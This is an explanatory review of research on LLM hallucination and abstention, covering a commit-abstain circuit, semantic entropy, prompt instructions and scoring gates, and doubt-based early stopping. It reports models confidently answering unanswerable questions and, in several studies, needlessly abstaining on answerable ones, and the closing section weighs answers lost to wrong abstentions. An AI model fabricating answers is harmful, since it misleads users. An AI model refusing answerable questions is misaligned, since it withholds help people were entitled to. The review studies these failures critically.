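According to Anthropic's 2025 account of a language model's internal workings, the model refuses to answer by default, and recognising a known name switches the refusal off. This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. That could explain an invented dissertation title, since a model may have encountered a researcher's name many times without learning the title. The names in PhantomBench consist of familiar pieces, which might switch off the refusal in the same way, but Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' internal states.

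Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision more generally. A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues collected tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and treated all others as beginning an answer. For a question x, they defined the margin

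Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens).

The margin was measured before the model had produced any text. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the most likely abstaining token.

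Researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions. One set included questions that nobody can answer definitively. Another paired questions with passages, some of which lacked the answer. The third required several steps of reasoning, and the researchers had removed a necessary document from some of its questions. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

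The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. However, it was positive, meaning the model leaned towards answering, for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the models contain information about whether a question is unanswerable but do not use it. The results only partly support this. An AUROC of 0.811 means that when an answerable question is paired at random with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question has the higher margin about one time in five, and no threshold on the margin can separate those pairs correctly.

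### Components that favour answering or abstaining

To find which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head, which moves information between tokens, and every feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. The components whose dials resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of a model's components, formed what they call the commit-abstain circuit.

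Components that favour answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. On average, the margin in favour of answering rose through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model ended up abstaining, then fell sharply in the cases where it did. In this account, a model answers an unanswerable question when the late fall is too small to cancel the earlier rise.

Strengthening the abstaining components makes a model more likely to abstain, but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. At up to three times their normal strength, these components cut the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions with a negative margin from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effects.

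The two labels are also less clear-cut than they sound. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly favour answering, many more decisions flipped from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%). They propose that these components help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so removing them impairs that ability.

### A small policy that reads the signals

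The margin sums the contributions of all the model's components, which can hide useful patterns. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict whether a question is answerable from the separate contributions of the circuit's components. On held-out questions, this raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network given the contributions of the same number of random components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%.

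Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. The policy reduced wrong abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered anyway fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The policy therefore corrected excessive caution more than hallucination, at least on these questions.

Detection does not require the circuit either. HaMI, an earlier detector trained on the models' full internal states, reached 79.2% on the same questions, about two points below the circuit-based detector, which used far fewer inputs.

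On two sets of questions it had not trained on, the policy also beat the plain margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average. It adds little computation because the model does not have to generate extra answers, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of commercial chatbots do not have.

It also addresses a narrower problem than hallucination in general, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about a dissertation's title is answerable, even if a particular model never learned the answer.

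### Disagreement among repeated answers

A test from outside the model is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if an entailment model judges that each implies the other. The score is

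SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i.

Suppose a chatbot is asked for a person's birthday ten times and answers 3 July six times, 15 June three times and 1 January once. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten agreed, it would be 0 even if the date were wrong, so entropy cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently.

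Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) tested semantic entropy on four models in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, using 20 answers per question. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 76% to 87% of hallucinations on trivia questions, but only 51% to 57% on conversations about a passage.

The labels may make the method look better than it is. The researchers counted a question as good only if at least 18 of the 20 answers resembled the reference answer. A question with ten right answers and ten wrong ones was therefore labeled bad, and it also has high disagreement. A system that shows the user a single answer would answer it correctly half the time.

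They also combined semantic entropy with three related scores. The program calculated how unusual each score would be among questions known to be good, and flagged the question if the scores were unusual enough taken together. The combination detected 57% to 71% of bad cases on conversations and 82% to 91% on trivia. It was more dependable than most of the single scores, one of which detected as few as 30% on trivia. But all four scores measure disagreement among the same 20 answers, so none helps when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

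Semantic entropy does even worse on questions that have no answer. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, its AUROC averaged about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A model may give the same unsupported answer every time, or consistently abstain, and the entropy is low in both cases.

Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. The model has to produce 10 or 20 answers instead of one, and another model then has to compare their meanings. Twenty answers form 190 pairs. In *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for this second step by comparing embeddings, which a program can compute for all the answers at once. Their score had an average AUROC of 0.793 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, and did about as well as semantic entropy.

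Embeddings are more useful here than for checking an answer against documents, partly because Sankalpana and colleagues used a strict cut-off. Changing a date barely moves an embedding, so a loose cut-off would treat two different birthdays as the same answer. The strictest setting they tried worked best, treating answers as similar only if their embeddings were almost identical. They tested only older models with about 7 billion parameters, and their method still requires the model to produce every answer.

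### Instructions and combined gates

The cheapest trigger is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to abstain if it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with an automatic gate that computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A is the share of three answers that agree. P measures how much the answer overlaps with the answer to a rephrased question. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate needs at least four answers in place of one.

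Hintsanen tested both methods on 50 questions of five kinds. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on four of the five kinds. The first row shows the number of correct answers, and the other rows show how many questions the model answered when it should have abstained.

| Ten questions of each kind | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct answers | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
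| Sources that contradict each other | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pressure to answer confidently | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate did badly when two sources contradicted each other. The model consistently followed one source, so its answers agreed with one another and contained words from the supplied text. With A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, the lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases, S is 0.54, and the answer narrowly passes. This resembles a consistent false belief, except that a careful reader would have seen the conflict in the supplied text.

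The instruction worked much better, but it also eliminated one correct answer in ten. Hintsanen concludes that the two methods should be combined because each fails where the other succeeds. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, however, the combination did no better than the instruction alone. It helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the three models, reducing its unsupported answers from three to two of the 50 questions (6% to 4%).

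In a second test, GPT-3.5-turbo received 100 general questions with no supporting text. The instruction made it abstain on 62 of them, and the gate blocked all 100. The gate seemed more valuable here, but the test counted every block as correct, including any that withheld a true answer. C is always 0 without supporting text, so an answer passes only if A + P is at least 1.35. A chatbot that answers from memory could not use the gate at this setting, because it would hardly ever answer.

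### Signs of doubt in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often express doubt while working on a problem and then answer anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a way to act on these doubts. They compared models' reasoning on school mathematics problems and on versions missing a necessary fact, and used the differences to compile a list of 102 expressions of uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine".

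Their program counts these expressions as the model reasons and, every 250 tokens, divides the count by the length of the reasoning so far. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program stops the model, and the system can then abstain or ask the user for the missing information.

The program uses only solvable problems to set the threshold. It records the highest density of doubt in each one, then applies conformal calibration, as Sinha did for unsupported answers. Here the method limits the share of solvable problems that the system abandons, for example to 5%. Xie and colleagues argue that using only solvable problems is more practical, since developers can collect them easily but can't anticipate every way a user's question might be flawed.

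The limit may not hold for harder problems, which may provoke more doubt even when they are solvable. The method doesn't require repeated answers, and stopping early saves computation. However, it needs access to the written reasoning and can't detect errors that the model makes without expressing doubt.

### Good answers lost to abstention

Benchmarks tend to understate the harm of wrong abstentions because they contain a much larger share of unanswerable questions than most chatbots receive. About half of the questions in the study by Nguyen and colleagues were unanswerable. If a chatbot received 1,000 questions, of which 50 were unanswerable, and their trained policy kept the same error rates, it would wrongly abstain nearly twice as often as it would if half were unanswerable.

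The policy would abstain on about 38 of the 50 unanswerable questions and about 121 of the 950 answerable ones, so about three quarters of its abstentions would be mistakes. Without the policy, the models would abstain correctly on about 35 questions and mistakenly on about 304.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the system does after abstaining. If it can search the web or ask the user a question, a mistaken abstention causes only a short delay. If it just declines, the user loses an answer that may well have been right. Developers can raise the threshold for abstaining so that fewer correct answers are lost, but the system will then answer more of the unanswerable questions.
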